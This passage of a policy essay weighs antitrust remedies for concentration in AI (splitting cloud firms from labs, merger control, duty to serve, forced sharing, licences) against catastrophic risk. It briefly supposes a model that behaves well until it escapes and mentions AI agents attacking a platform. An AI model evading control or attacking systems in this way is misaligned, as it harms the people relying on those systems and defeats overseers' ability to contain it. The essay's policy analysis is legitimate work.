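The same national security argument once protected AT&T. The government sued in 1949 to separate the telephone company from its equipment maker, but the Defense Department objected that the company was vital to military work. Under a 1956 settlement, AT&T kept the business but had to license its patents, mostly without charge. The Defense Department objected again before the 1982 break-up but failed to prevent it. National security is therefore a reason to examine a remedy carefully, but it doesn't justify trusting one supplier. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that concentration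 is itself a security risk, because the failure of one company or factory could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Wheeler warns that a financial crash could undo years of enforcement if dominant firms absorbed their failing rivals. The failing-firm defence in merger law makes this easier, because it can justify an otherwise illegal purchase if the company would go under and has tried and failed to find a less harmful buyer. A failing AI lab has little time to search, because its researchers can leave within weeks. Authorities could decide in advance which buyers they would accept, and could let a lab sell its computing contracts and its models separately.

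### Whether these remedies reduce the risk of loss of control

Separation would probably weaken a lab less than people expect. If Google's model team got compute at half the market price and separation made it pay the full price, the same budget would buy half as much. By the 2020 scaling estimate, that would raise its models' error only slightly. If the team's spending on compute tripled each year, it would return to its old level of compute in under eight months. Another lab might also rent the chips it gave up.

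Separating cloud companies from AI labs could strengthen or weaken their incentives to be careful. A cloud company with no lab of its own would earn money whichever lab won, so it would have less reason to help one lab hurry. It might also be more willing to report a customer's dangerous experiment, though it would risk losing the customer. But a lab without a rich parent company would depend more on outside investors and might rush out products to satisfy them.

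The conflict is sharper in merger control. In Gan's model, a merger that reduced three racing labs to two would make a catastrophe much less likely. A competition authority would have strong reason to block that merger, and after the engineers' case it could hardly accept the argument that less competition would be safer. The merger would also make it easier for a small group to gain exclusive access to the most capable AI. Blocking Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face raises no such conflict, because it would not affect the number of frontier labs.

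A duty to serve every customer could increase catastrophic risk if it forced cloud companies to rent compute to a reckless lab. Letting them refuse on safety grounds would solve that problem but give them an excuse to exclude competitors. The best answer is probably for a public authority to set the safety conditions and apply them to the cloud companies' own labs as well.

The danger of forced sharing depends on what companies must share. Google's search data can help a competitor answer questions without teaching it much about building a more dangerous model. Sharing weights or training methods would be riskier, and nobody could undo it. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law journal article, proposes mandatory disclosure of training results. Disclosing them to a regulator would help it supervise the lab. Publishing them would also help trailing labs catch up, and in the race model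 of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead means less safety.

Interoperability does little about loss of control. It helps customers leave a product when they can see its faults, but they would have no reason to leave a model that behaves well until it escapes. Public compute would reduce the risk if safety researchers used it to test models independently of the labs, but could increase it if the government used it to launch another frontier competitor.

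None of these remedies limits which AI systems a lab may train or regulates how it contains them. Reducing corporate power might make such rules easier to pass, as the antimonopoly groups hope, but legislators would still have to pass them.

### What safety rules do about market power

Safety rules are just as incomplete, because they don't address market power. Tech Policy Press' *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* points out that the EU's AI Act bases intervention on the risk of an application rather than the supplier's market power. A company that complies can therefore still sign exclusive contracts or overcharge its customers.

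Some safety duties can add to the power of large AI companies. If cloud companies must identify customers and monitor large training runs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google will learn more about labs that compete with their own. The FTC's staff had already raised concerns about access to partners' confidential information. Strict security rules also give companies a good reason to publish less, which makes it harder for newcomers to learn from their work.

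Safety reports could help competition authorities. A safety agency that inspects the models a company uses internally could measure how much more capable they are than the ones it sells. The agency would need legal permission to share this information with the competition authority, and both would have to keep it from the company's rivals.

### Combining the two

The conditions in Narechania and Sitaraman's draft suggest a licence for the largest cloud companies that combines antitrust and safety rules. It could require them to identify customers who train frontier models, serve every qualified customer on published terms, and keep information about those customers from their own model teams. Reports of dangerous training would go directly to a public agency. The licence would apply to perhaps three companies, all of which can afford it, so it would be unlikely to keep start-ups out.

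Congress could also pair compulsory tests for frontier models with structural limits on the largest cloud companies. These companies might keep small investments in a lab but give up board seats, exclusive contracts and any right to see its unreleased work. The lab could then change providers if its investor pressed it to release a model early. To avoid interrupting safety work, it would need time to move and guaranteed compute until the move was complete. Congress should not delay the tests for this restructuring, which could take years.

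Merger settlements are a quicker way to impose conditions. If the Justice Department allows the Hugging Face deal, it could ask a court to order equal technical support for rival chips and appoint a monitor to check compliance. The government might also want security conditions, because OpenAI's agents attacked the platform in July. Those would be harder to justify under antitrust law, which is concerned with competition, so a safety agency should impose them.

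The same division between competition law and safety rules would help when a frontier lab fails. A bankruptcy court may treat the weights of a dangerous model as an asset to sell to the highest bidder. Competition law could keep the dominant firm from buying them, but a safety rule would have to ensure that the buyer could protect them from theft.

Two agencies can obstruct each other, so the law should specify what each one decides. The competition authority could judge prices, contracts and mergers, while the safety agency would judge whether a remedy would spread a dangerous capability. Before setting a licence condition, the safety agency would have to publish an estimate of how many developers could meet it. Putting both jobs in one agency would be simpler, but a company that captured it would escape both kinds of control.
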